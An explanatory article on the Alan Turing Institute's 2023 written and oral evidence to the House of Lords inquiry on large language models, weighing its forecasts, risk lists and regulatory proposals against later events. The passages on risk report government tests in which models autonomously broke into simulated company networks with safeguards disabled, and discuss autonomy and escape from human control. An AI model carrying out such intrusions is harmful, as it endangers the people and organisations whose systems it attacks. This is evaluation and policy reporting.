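# The Alan Turing Institute's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models

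## The inquiry, the institute and how the submission was written

The Alan Turing Institute, which its staff call the Turing, is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2023 it sent 36 pages of written evidence to an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, ran the inquiry. The committee published the evidence as LLM0081 and later cited it in its own report.

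### The inquiry

The House of Lords is the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. It appoints select committees, which are small cross-party groups of members, to investigate a subject and report back. The committee that ran this inquiry covers the media, digital and creative industries. A committee collects written evidence by publishing a list of questions that any person or organisation may answer, and oral evidence by questioning invited witnesses, normally in public. Neither the evidence nor the committee's report binds the government. By convention, ministers reply to the report within two months, and they can reject every recommendation.

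Stowell's committee opened the inquiry on 7 July 2023 with a notice, *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), and set a deadline of 5 September for written evidence. Hearings ran from 12 September to 28 November. UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023), the official list of the inquiry's papers, dates the report to 2 February 2024 and the government's response to 2 May. The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024. According to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), the motion was only that the House "takes note" of the report, which committed nobody to anything.

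The committee asked six main questions, with eight subsidiary ones beneath them:

1. How will large language models develop over the next three years?
2. What are the greatest opportunities and risks in that time?
3. How adequately does the government's AI White Paper deal with these models, and do they need rules of their own?
4. Do the UK's regulators have enough expertise and resources?
5. What regulatory and non-regulatory options are there?
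6. How does the UK's approach compare with those of the EU, the US and China?

The Turing's contributors answered in that order, under the committee's headings. The committee did not ask in its questions whether the UK should build its own model, although it took up the subject later. The three-year forecast period ended in the second half of 2026, so readers can now check the forecasts against events.

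In its final report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee counted 41 expert witnesses and over 900 pages of written evidence. OpenAI, Google, Meta, publishers, regulators and many academics made submissions, and the Turing's 36 pages were at most 4% of the total. But the Turing is also the only organisation that the committee's witness list shows at two separate hearings, and its director of foundational AI research, the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, was the committee's specialist adviser. Wooldridge agreed with the institute not to disclose information about the inquiry, and to stay out of work meant to influence policy on its core topics until it ended. The restrictions mattered because, as Wooldridge mentions in the University of Oxford's *Professor of Computer Science assists House of Lords committee as specialist advisor*, he helped the committee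 with open and closed models, a subject on which the Turing had argued a position in its evidence.

### The technology and the White Paper

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. According to the committee, a developer first designs the software and gathers the text, often with programs that copy web pages. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers (also called weights) that determine its answers. Further training, known as fine-tuning, can adapt the model to a particular task. LLMs produce text based on what is probable and plausible, which is partly why they "hallucinate", or make convincing but false statements.

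LLMs are a type of foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other people can adapt to many tasks. One company may build the model, a second may fine-tune it, and a third may put it in a customer-service chatbot or a medical product. Because of this chain of suppliers, the models fit awkwardly into the government's existing regulatory plan.

The government had published the plan, the AI White Paper, in March 2023. (A white paper sets out what ministers intend to do, sometimes ahead of legislation.) It proposed no new AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles to AI within their own remits:

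- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Some of those regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority, oversee one sector. Others, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority, deal with one kind of problem wherever it arises. The reasoning was that risk depends on use. On 17 October, for example, Florian Ostmann of the Turing told the committee that an LLM that writes poetry poses different risks from one that recommends medical treatment (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

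Katherine Holden of the trade association techUK said at the same hearing that the UK has more than 95 regulators. The White Paper provided for a central function, a government team that would coordinate and support them so that they did not contradict one another or leave gaps. The principles would have no legal force at first, and ministers had set no date for a legal duty to consider them. Inside Global Tech's *UK House of Lords Announces Inquiry into Large Language Models* (2023) describes the Lords inquiry as Parliament's first evaluation of this approach. Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models* (2023) reports that another inquiry, into AI governance, began in October 2022, before the White Paper came out.

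### What the Turing had at stake

Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder of research, set up the Turing in 2015. The council supplied the institute's core grant, and universities, government bodies, companies and charities paid for other work. The state was therefore the institute's main funder, the audience for its advice and at times its client. For example, the Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, had commissioned the Turing's study of what regulators needed to handle AI.

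The White Paper also recognised the "central role" of the AI Standards Hub, which the Turing leads with two partners. In the submission, the contributors welcomed this and listed other changes that the Turing had asked for after an earlier draft, including a fuller account of fairness and an acknowledgement that regulators needed central support. It is unclear how far the Turing caused these changes and how far officials made them for other reasons. The committee was asking the institute to assess a plan that it had helped to shape and in which it had a role.

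The Turing also had something to lose, because a government with its own AI experts has less need of an outside institute. The government had just set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, with £100 million, to bring specialists in the most advanced models into the civil service. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told the committee on 12 September that when he arrived, he had found only one researcher with a machine-learning background in the responsible department. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning on the same panel, said this made him "a little annoyed", because he and others had spent years linking government to the Turing and to publicly funded research. The *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day also records his complaint that existing investments had received little attention. The Turing's request that academics get early access to frontier models, the most capable of their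 time, was a reasonable safety measure that would also have benefited its own researchers.

### Who wrote the submission

The document names 27 contributors. Ten came from the Turing's Public Policy Programme, including its director, Helen Margetts, and its head of ethics research, David Leslie; five of the ten were research assistants. Another five were in a team working on research tools and open practices, and two were in the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the institute's security policy centre. Three people listed only outside affiliations: Philip Torr, who holds a chair in computer vision and machine learning at Oxford, and two doctoral researchers. The contributors' listed posts are mostly in governance, ethics and open research, with a minority in technical AI. This mix suits questions three to six of the inquiry better than question one, which called for a technical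 forecast.

The Turing presented the response as a synthesis of the perspectives of researchers "with expertise and interest" in LLMs, so it drew on people who wanted to take part and was not a survey of the institute. It shows that the institute was willing to put these views before Parliament under its own name. The contributors include two strategic support officers, and the contact address belongs to the director's office, which suggests that management was involved. The document doesn't show how many of the 27 contributors held a given view, who objected, or who drafted which paragraph, so readers can't tell whether the whole group debated a statement or one specialist wrote it and nobody questioned it.

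Some passages therefore carry more institutional weight than others. The main recommendations on the White Paper repeat what the Turing had already told the government in a formal response, while the forecasts have no such backing. Omissions carry the least weight. For example, the submission takes no position on a British sovereign model, but this doesn't imply that the Turing opposed one.

Agreement between the Turing and other witnesses also needs to be interpreted with some care, because the UK's AI policy community is small. Margetts held posts at both the Turing and the Oxford Internet Institute, whose *Written evidence (LLM0074)* includes a profile of a researcher who worked part-time at the Turing.

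### The Turing's recommendations of its own work

Much of the advice in the submission leads back to things the Turing had made. Five stand out:

- *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a CETaS report with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. The contributors took their summary table of policy options from it and referred readers to it for how the options would work in practice.
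- *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), the study that the Office for AI commissioned. It supplied a scheme for judging whether regulators are ready for AI at three levels: individual staff, whole organisations, and the wider system of education and cooperation around them.
- The AI Standards Hub, a partnership with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. Its database held 345 relevant standards, and the contributors reported that none specifically addressed the development or governance of LLMs.
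- The process-based governance framework, from the Turing's ethics guidance for the public sector. A team using it assigns responsibility for each step of an AI project, from design to deployment, and keeps records that an auditor can follow. The contributors wanted LLM developers to adopt frameworks of this kind.
- Argument-based assurance, in which developers build a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system has some property such as safety or fairness. The contributors called it "a tool worth considering".

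Several contributors recommended their own publications. Leslie wrote the ethics guidance and, with Margetts and Jacob Pratt, helped write the regulatory capacity study. Ardi Janjeva of CETaS was lead author of the resilience report.

The Turing had relevant expertise. The government had paid for its capacity study and cited it in the White Paper, and the Information Commissioner's Office had put its name to the Turing's guidance on explaining AI decisions. People from other organisations also supported the general approach. At the 17 October hearing, Holden agreed "completely" with Ostmann that standards, auditing and assurance were important, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, also stressed audit and assurance. The committee later called for accredited standards and common auditing methods.

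The submission offers much less support for the particular products. The contributors gave no trial results for the governance framework or the assurance method and did not compare either with a competitor, although they mentioned a government collection of other assurance techniques. They disclosed the Turing's leading role in the Hub but included no general statement of interests. Committee members followed a stricter rule, and Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie declared her seat on the board of the British Library only because the library houses the Turing.

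Expertise and self-interest both shaped these passages, and they are hard to separate because an institute that has spent years on a problem will tend to think its own answer is good. The diagnosis, that standards for LLMs were missing and that smaller regulators lacked skills, deserves more trust than the recommended tools, because witnesses with other interests described much the same problem. The Turing's place in the White Paper may have had a subtler effect. Its contributors found serious gaps in the plan, but all their remedies added to it rather than replacing it.

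### The two witnesses

Neither of the people who spoke for the Turing in person is among the 27 contributors. Jean Innes, who introduced herself as the incoming chief executive, gave evidence at the first hearing on 12 September, a week after the deadline for written submissions. She had trained in bioscience and worked in government. She sat with Hogarth, Lawrence and Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI, and the session mostly covered broad questions of strategy.

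Ostmann appeared on 17 October with Birtwistle and Holden to discuss the White Paper in detail. He was head of AI governance and regulatory innovation in the Public Policy Programme, where ten of the contributors worked, and had co-written the regulatory capacity study. He told the committee that he also led the Turing's work on the Standards Hub. His evidence is the better guide to what the written recommendations meant in practice.

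Lord Lipsey told Innes that people had for years thought of the Turing as "the gold standard", but that he had noticed growing criticism of its "sense of direction", though not of the individuals who worked there. He wondered whether her recent appointment was related, and asked her to outline the criticisms and answer them. She asked only to answer them. "I do not accept the criticisms," she replied. "Our track record speaks for itself."

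As evidence, according to the transcript, she cited the institute's work with the defence and security community, including its status as MI5's first public partner, and a project with the University of Exeter and the national air traffic service to make air traffic control more resilient. She also pointed to the institute's February 2023 strategy, published before she arrived, which concentrated on a few key challenges. She did not answer the first half of the question, so the critics' case was left out of the record. She also did not mention any work on language models, the subject of the inquiry. Lipsey then moved on to European research funding. In 2025, ministers pressed the institute to concentrate on defence and national security.

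## What it said about future capabilities and risk

The contributors took about two pages to answer the committee's first question, on how LLMs would develop over three years. They often used "likely" and "may", and gave no probabilities. The three years ended in September 2026.

### The forecast

The Alan Turing Institute's evidence said that its contributors "do not anticipate a major technological breakthrough", except in integrating more modalities (types of data, such as images or sound) or other related technologies into the same models. It also warned that breakthroughs are hard to predict because the leading companies disclose so little. It gave more weight to the claim that LLMs could have large effects without any breakthrough, just by companies using the existing technology more widely and connecting it to other software.

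The contributors expected models to keep growing, "contrary to what some companies have publicly announced", but said they did not know what growth would bring. Many of the previous year's new abilities had come simply from training larger models on more of the same kind of data. It was unclear why a large model could write convincing poetry on a given topic and a smaller one could not.

Most of the forecasts were right about direction and too cautious about size.

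| Forecast, 2023 to 2026 | Qualification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No major breakthrough | Except from new modalities or related technologies | Wrong on capabilities, arguable on methods |
| Large effects from existing technology | None | Plausible, but hard to separate from the effects of newer methods |
| Larger models with unpredictable abilities | "Likely", despite chip shortages | Right, but developers also found another way to scale |
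| More integration with other software | "Likely" | Right, and understated |
| More open models | None | Right |
| Limits from scarce chips and AI-generated data | "May" limit development | No general slowdown |
| Better code assistants, which for now need human correction | Improvement expected "over time" | Right on improvement, too cautious about its extent |

Whether a breakthrough happened depends on the definition. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Judged by what the models could do, the forecast was wrong. The contributors could fairly put the advance under their exception for related technologies,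 because these were still LLMs and reinforcement learning was an old technique. But that exception is wide enough to cover almost anything, so the forecast gives a policymaker little to plan with.

The integration forecast was more accurate. In 2023 most attempts to connect LLMs to other software were prototypes, although add-ons already let ChatGPT browse the internet, run code and place orders. Developers have since built agents, which carry out long sequences of actions by themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, reported in its first trends report in December 2025 that models' success rate on hour-long software tasks was over 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023.

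The same figures are relevant to the forecast about code. The contributors had described assistants whose output was sometimes inaccurate or insecure, and which saved less time than they might because AI-written code could be harder to debug. At the end of 2025, a 40% success rate still left many failures to correct. But by then Anthropic and OpenAI were selling agents that edit a whole project and run its tests, a much larger job than suggesting the next few lines. On 3 September 2026, days before the period ended, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026), it was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step guidance.

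The contributors considered scaling only in training. Reasoning models and agents also improve when they use more computation on each task. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, testers let Anthropic's model use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) on an attempt, and its performance was still rising at that limit. Developers could therefore get better performance from a model without making it larger.

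The predicted limits did not stop any of this. To support their concern about data, the contributors cited a 2023 paper by Alemohammad and colleagues, who found that image generators deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on generated images without enough fresh real ones. Developers learned to select which generated data to use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model. Chip shortages may have held back smaller developers, but not the field as a whole. Open models also spread as predicted. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

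Others made bolder forecasts at the time. In its final report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing leaps and thought AI might automate some of the work of building AI, which the Turing's forecast did not cover. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, went further at the first hearing, when Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked the witnesses to separate hype from reality. According to the committee's transcript, Hogarth said that if he had to choose he would pick "underhyped", because people do not think intuitively in exponentials. He said the computing power behind a given model had grown 100 million times in a decade (the committee later printed a government figure of 55 million) and might grow up to a million times more in the next ten years. It is too early to judge that forecast, but his general expectation of surprise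 has held up better than the Turing's written evidence.

Jean Innes, the Turing's incoming chief executive, did not choose between the two words. She called herself "fundamentally an optimist", citing personalised teaching and help with writing code.

### The list of risks

The evidence grouped risks by three stages of an AI system's life: design, training and testing; first use; and long-term spread through society. Several harms start before anyone uses the model. Training data contains social biases that the model can reproduce, training takes a great deal of energy, and some developers depend on workers in countries with weak labour protection to label data and flag harmful content. Once the model is in use, people who rely on its hallucinations without checking may make serious errors, but checking everything loses much of the time saved. Over the longer term, a few companies that control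 data, computing and engineering could gain economic power and social influence.

The contributors also warned about deliberate misuse. LLMs could gather scattered personal details into profiles and use them to tailor disinformation, and in the worst case democracies could no longer sustain an informed electorate. Fraudsters could work faster, more convincingly and with less skill, and autonomous agents might bring "a step change in quantity". LLMs might also help people make biological, nuclear or conventional weapons, or launch cyberattacks. The contributors pointed out that the harm may arrive before the benefit, because a legitimate product has to pass quality checks before release, while a criminal can tolerate a tool that often fails.

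The list is broad, but the contributors did not rank the risks or estimate their likelihood. The committee used the scale of the government's National Risk Register, which runs from minor to catastrophic, and judged that the most immediate security risks would have minor to moderate effects. It treated terrorism and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse separately, and neither has a heading in the Turing's list. Innes named mass disinformation, short-term effects on the labour market and large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks. The written list also has no heading for job losses, although the contributors wanted someone to monitor effects on employment after deployment.

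The contributors wrote that the carbon footprint of LLMs was "expected to decrease". They argued that the energy used in training is spread over a model's many uses, which need not take much energy themselves, and that researchers were finding ways to cut emissions. Agents undermine the first reason, since a single agent task can now consume tens of millions of tokens. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres' electricity use would more than double by 2030, with AI as the main driver.

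### Immediate and "speculative" risks

The contributors divided risks into "those that affect us now" and "speculative risks and existential concerns", meaning threats to humanity's survival. They thought media coverage focused too much on the second group. They wrote that these risks were worth considering but should not distract from immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and "enabling malicious actors".

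The last example is a problem because the Turing's own list includes help with biological and nuclear weapons under "enabling malicious actors". That is a typical frontier risk because it depends on what the most advanced models can do, and in September 2023 nobody had shown that it was affecting anyone. The contributors wrote only that sophisticated LLMs "may have the potential" to give such help. Their division mixes up how soon a harm could happen, how good the evidence for it is, and how bad it would be. Biased recruitment software is a present and well-documented harm. An engineered pandemic would be far worse and could conceivably come soon, but the evidence for that risk was thin.

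The contributors based that evidence on *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice and colleagues, 2023), which describes a classroom exercise. Students and instructors without a science background formed three groups of three or four and spent one hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, about agents that could cause a pandemic. The students had already heard experts discuss the subject. All the groups had chatbots, so the exercise could not show how much they would have found with a search engine alone, and nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". The Turing's contributors quoted the alarming results but left out this warning. The committee also cited the exercise without describing its design, but added that an attacker would still need some expertise,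 the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities.

In February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) reported a much stronger test, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from three companies with some safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence, which was not a significant difference.

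The trial does not show that the risk is zero. So few people finished that the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that LLM access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. The models also date from a year before the forecast period ended, and the trial did not measure the effect on trained biologists.

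The results help explain why tests of knowledge can mislead. The AI Security Institute found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts at answering biology questions, but warned that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the support a researcher gives in the laboratory. In 2023 the contributors had grounds to take the weapons risk seriously, but they did not have grounds to present an hour of chatbot answers as a sign that it was already here.

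Cyberattack capabilities developed differently, perhaps because software can carry out an entire attack. In 2023 Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told the committee that LLMs made attackers more efficient and lowered the barriers to entry, but had not radically increased what attackers could do. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly protected, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the AI Security Institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

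Another result came after the forecast period. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had broken into a better-protected network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show how the models perform in public use. OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Astra before the three years ended, although it delayed public access, so the ability probably existed within the period.

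A capable model does not necessarily cause harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, even though the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Within three years, though, the Turing's single heading of cyberattack had come to cover both better phishing emails and AI systems that can take over a network by themselves. Better phishing emails were an immediate risk in 2023, when many people would have called an AI network takeover speculative.

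### The committee's findings and the order of priorities

The committee divided the risks more finely, separating near-term security risks from catastrophic ones, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage. It concluded that catastrophic risks were not likely within three years, but it could not rule them out. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators, and it called this an "intelligence blind spot". The three-year period ends in February 2027, and no LLM-enabled event on that scale had hit the UK by December 2026.

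The committee was firmer about existential risks. It judged it "almost certain" that none would materialise within three years and "highly likely" that none would within a decade, and it described wider concerns as "exaggerated". The three-year judgement looks safe, but the ten-year one has less support because the committee itself found no consensus about long-term likelihood. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had told members that LLMs lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans, but that he could not be certain the gap would take more than 20 years to close. Agents have since made progress on that weakness, though they remain a long way from escaping human control. The government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that testers had seen early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy only in controlled experiments.

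The committee agreed with the Turing that ministers should concentrate more on near-term harms. This is sensible because people suffer from fraud and discrimination today, and regulators already have some powers to act. Several witnesses also suspected that large AI companies talked up distant dangers to win rules that would keep out competitors. Some of the work on near-term harms, such as setting up a system for reporting incidents, will also help if incidents become more serious.

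The opposing argument is about preparation time. Hogarth told the committee that his taskforce had put cyber and biological threats first because acting late could do so much harm. Baroness Harding of Winscombe pointed out that he had no ethicist on his advisory board, and later asked whether the taskforce was there to reduce risks rather than promote opportunities. He replied that it was "a sequencing challenge", and that the taskforce would build up its other work in parallel. An example from Innes supports Hogarth's case. She said that Parliament passed its law on human fertilisation and embryology 12 years after the first birth by in vitro fertilisation, and that with AI "we do not have 12 years". Google DeepMind said in written evidence that once a developer has released an open model, nobody can take its capabilities back.

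Regulators should give immediate harms priority in their time and enforcement budgets. But governments should start research and testing on severe risks before any harm is documented, because if they wait they will begin too late. The committee partly accepted this argument. It thought catastrophe unlikely, but asked the government's testers to publish warning indicators "as an immediate priority".

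### Seeing risk coming

The contributors wanted ministers to take future risks into account, and some of their most practical ideas were about how to anticipate them. They proposed a voluntary scheme in which AI companies would tell a central government body what a model was for, how much computing power its training had used, how it had scored on standard tests and what data it had been trained on. The body would pass this information on to policymakers and regulators. Academics would get early access to frontier models and industry data, under confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules, because most of the public expertise was in universities. The government would also track large purchases of GPUs, the chips used to train LLMs, as an indirect sign of coming developments. They also said researchers needed better evaluations, since existing tests could not establish what a new model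 was capable of.

Tracking chips was the weakest of these ideas. British purchase records reveal little about companies that train their models abroad, and the contributors themselves noted that many developers of the most powerful models were based outside the UK. Chip counts also measure a company's computing capacity rather than what its models can do.

Voluntary access worked fairly well. By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models with the developers' cooperation. But the government relied mainly on experts it hired itself, as Hogarth had planned, rather than opening the models to universities in general.

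None of the proposals asked anyone to make numerical forecasts and check them later. Forecasters can do this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament with 172 questions, 38 of which now have known answers, including some on AI benchmarks. The AI Security Institute has also published estimates that can be checked against later results. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the next two models it reported on substantially exceeded both trends.

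The Turing's contributors said breakthroughs were hard to forecast because companies are secretive and because nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do. The AI Security Institute had far better access than the contributors, but after the December 2026 test, AFP reported in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that the speed of progress had still surprised it. The unpredictability of new models has proved a more serious obstacle than secrecy, and information sharing does not remove it.

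## What it asked for in regulation

The Alan Turing Institute's contributors supported the White Paper's plan to leave AI to existing regulators, and much of their advice dealt with the problems LLMs pose for that plan. Under the plan, each regulator looks at the outcomes of AI in its own field, but one LLM can affect banking, medicine and recruitment at the same time. They warned that regulators could therefore miss some risks, each assuming that another had dealt with them. Other risks could be covered by several regulators who interpret the principles differently. Companies would then get contradictory guidance, or look for the easiest set of rules.

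The contributors rejected regulating only high-risk uses, because they thought nobody could predict the risk of every possible use of a foundation model. They also thought the White Paper neglected deliberate misuse, since assigning blame afterwards does little to deter people who already expect to go to prison.

### The bank and the chatbot

At the hearing on 17 October 2023, Baroness Harding asked whether existing regulators could reach the developers of foundation models. According to the committee's transcript, Florian Ostmann gave the example of a financial company whose customer-service chatbot relies on something like ChatGPT, which another company built.

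If the financial company is a bank, it is inside the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) perimeter, the legal boundary within which the FCA supervises firms. The developer is usually outside it. If the chatbot misleads a customer, the bank is responsible, because it cannot outsource its duties. But no rule makes the developer tell the bank how it built the model or used data, so the bank may have no way to check. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Competition and Markets Authority can pursue developers, but only over issues within their remits, such as data protection. If the fault lies elsewhere, there may be no regulator able to deal with it at its source.

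Ostmann thought the minimum remedy might be transparency or reporting requirements for developers. Zoë Webster of BT described the same problem from the position of a company using a model. She told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that BT would be accountable for faults in a model when "we have no idea what data it was trained on".

There is now a partial exception, because since January 2025 the financial regulators have had rules for suppliers that the Treasury designates as "critical third parties". But these rules are meant to keep financial services running if a major supplier fails, and would not ensure that a chatbot gives customers accurate answers.

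The other witnesses differed over how serious the gap was. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the medicines regulator could tell a developer to remove discrimination from a model used in a medical device, but could not make the developer do so for other users. He added that neither recruitment nor some government work, such as running the benefits system, had a regulator.

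Katherine Holden of techUK was more satisfied with regulators' existing powers. She said many regulators already had enough, and wanted a central review of the risks before anyone gave them more. One of her examples was the ICO's preliminary enforcement notice against Snap over its AI chatbot. But Snap, like the bank, was using another company's technology, in this case OpenAI's, so the example did not show that a regulator could act against the developer.

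Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models, had told the committee at its first hearing that his company "completely" supported the White Paper's approach. He still expected that developers of the most powerful models would at some point face a compulsory evaluation before release. The Turing's account of the problems was closest to Ada's, but the main measures it proposed were closer to techUK's.

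### An independent central function

The first of the Turing's three main requests was a clear plan for the central function, including what powers it would have and how it would work with regulators. The contributors wanted it to be able to settle disputes between regulators, and to be independent enough to judge whether the government's approach was working.

At the hearings, Jean Innes called a central risk function "extremely important", and Holden wanted a body that reported almost directly to Parliament, though she accepted that a statutory body would need more money and parliamentary time. Ostmann added that regulators themselves had asked for independence when the Turing interviewed them.

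In November 2023, a director at the communications regulator, Ofcom, still did not know what form the coordination teams would take. The department said the central functions had 23 staff, ten of them working on risk. The committee called the pace of work "inadequate" and asked for more resources and a progress report, but made no recommendation on independence.

In the government's response, which Parliament published in May, Michelle Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, said her department had set up a Central AI Risk Function and would next formally establish the structures for coordinating regulators. This gave the Turing part of what it wanted, but inside a ministry. Civil servants there can coordinate regulators, but they are badly placed to tell the public that their minister's policy is failing.

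### Sandboxes shared by several regulators

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under close supervision. The contributors wanted sandboxes that involved several regulators and sectors, since one LLM product may fall under more than one of either. Sir Patrick Vallance had already recommended a multi-regulator sandbox in a 2023 review for the government, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together four large regulators, had noted it in its work plan.

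The committee made no recommendation on shared sandboxes, and Donelan did not promise any. Vallance, by then a minister, replied for the new Labour government in the Lords debate of November 2024. In October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", a sandbox covering many sectors in which it could temporarily relax particular rules. This is similar in form to what the Turing requested, but its main purpose is to get products into use sooner, while the contributors also wanted sandboxes to help regulators develop rules that work across sectors.

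### Principles on a statutory footing

The contributors asked ministers to prioritise giving the White Paper's five principles legal force. They argued that this would "provide regulators with the appropriate powers and mandates" to make rules for LLMs, and that without it each regulator would interpret the principles through its existing duties.

That last claim is doubtful. The White Paper had suggested a duty to have regard to the principles, which would require regulators to consider them but would not widen their remits. In Ostmann's example, the FCA could consider fairness and transparency and still have no authority over the developer. To close that gap, Parliament would have to extend regulators' powers or put duties directly on developers.

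Neither of the Turing's witnesses pressed the request in person. Innes backed the sector-based approach and did not mention legal force. When Harding asked Ostmann how to improve regulators' ability to oversee LLMs, he referred the committee to the Turing's written response and suggested other legal changes, including one to let regulators share the results of their investigations. He also pointed out that some regulators cannot make rules, have few powers to demand information, or must go to court to enforce their decisions. Another witness, Birtwistle, raised the statutory duty. He called the White Paper's version "very minimalistic" and said some regulators privately doubted that it would affect their decisions. He wanted regulators to report to Parliament against measurable objectives.

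The committee recommended standardised powers for the main regulators to gather information about AI and carry out audits, with meaningful penalties for serious wrongdoing. It did not recommend a statutory duty. The powers were a better answer to the chatbot problem than a duty, provided they reached developers. Donelan agreed only to review gaps in regulators' powers. She had also issued guidance on the principles and asked key regulators to publish their AI plans by 30 April 2024.

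Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill that includes the five principles in November 2023 and again in March 2025. It would also create an AI authority, which the Turing had not asked for. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

### Money for regulators

The contributors said new funding "should be considered", especially for smaller regulators, and suggested a pooled team of experts. The committee wrote to ten regulators and found large differences in staffing. Ofcom had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which would have to deal with biased AI, had no data scientists or AI governance specialists.

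Birtwistle told the committee that regulators in fields such as aviation and medicine receive tens of millions of pounds a year, and that ministers should plan for funding on that scale. The government accepted the argument but announced only £10 million in total, or roughly £100,000 each if divided equally among the UK's regulators. Donelan conceded that this was not a "fix all".

### The longer list

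The contributors also described a wide range of other measures. They argued for some and only mentioned others, so not all of these measures were requests from the Turing.

| Measure | How firmly the contributors put it | What the committee recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | "One option" | Common audit methods, and audit powers for regulators |
| Impact assessments and bias reduction | Ministers "could" require them | No general requirement |
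| Standards for LLMs | Clearly favoured | Accredited standards, quickly |
| Registration of developers | The "more feasible" step in the near term | Nothing specific |
| Licensing of developers | "Could help" | Nothing specific |
| Collecting and analysing incidents | "Crucial" | Nothing specific |
| Release in stages | "Can also help" | Power to suspend a release |
| Monitoring after release | "Should" include effects on society | Ways to track released models |
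| "Red lines" for some uses | Firm in principle, but without detail | No red lines, though it was too early for high-stakes uses |
| Legal responsibility for producers of large base models | An example of a possible approach | A Law Commission review of liability |

Under the audit proposal, developers would have to supply evidence that their systems had certain properties, and an outside body would verify it. This would save public money, but the outside body would need considerable skill and access. An auditor with full access can examine a model's components, not just its answers to questions. The contributors did not say who should verify the evidence, and the committee found that many regulators lacked the expertise for technical audits.

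Registration would mean collecting basic facts about the developers of the most sophisticated LLMs and checking whether use of their models might break export controls or other laws. Licensing would let the state refuse permission, perhaps based on computing power or intended use. The evidence sensibly puts registration first, since a regulator can hardly license companies it has not identified.

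The Institute's red lines were much vaguer. It wrote that LLMs should not be used for some kinds of decision-making for the foreseeable future, and named autonomous agents as a "primary concern". It did not list the decisions or say who would enforce the limits.

### Open and closed models

The contributors wrote that rules should cover both open and closed models, and that "neither is inherently a safer approach".

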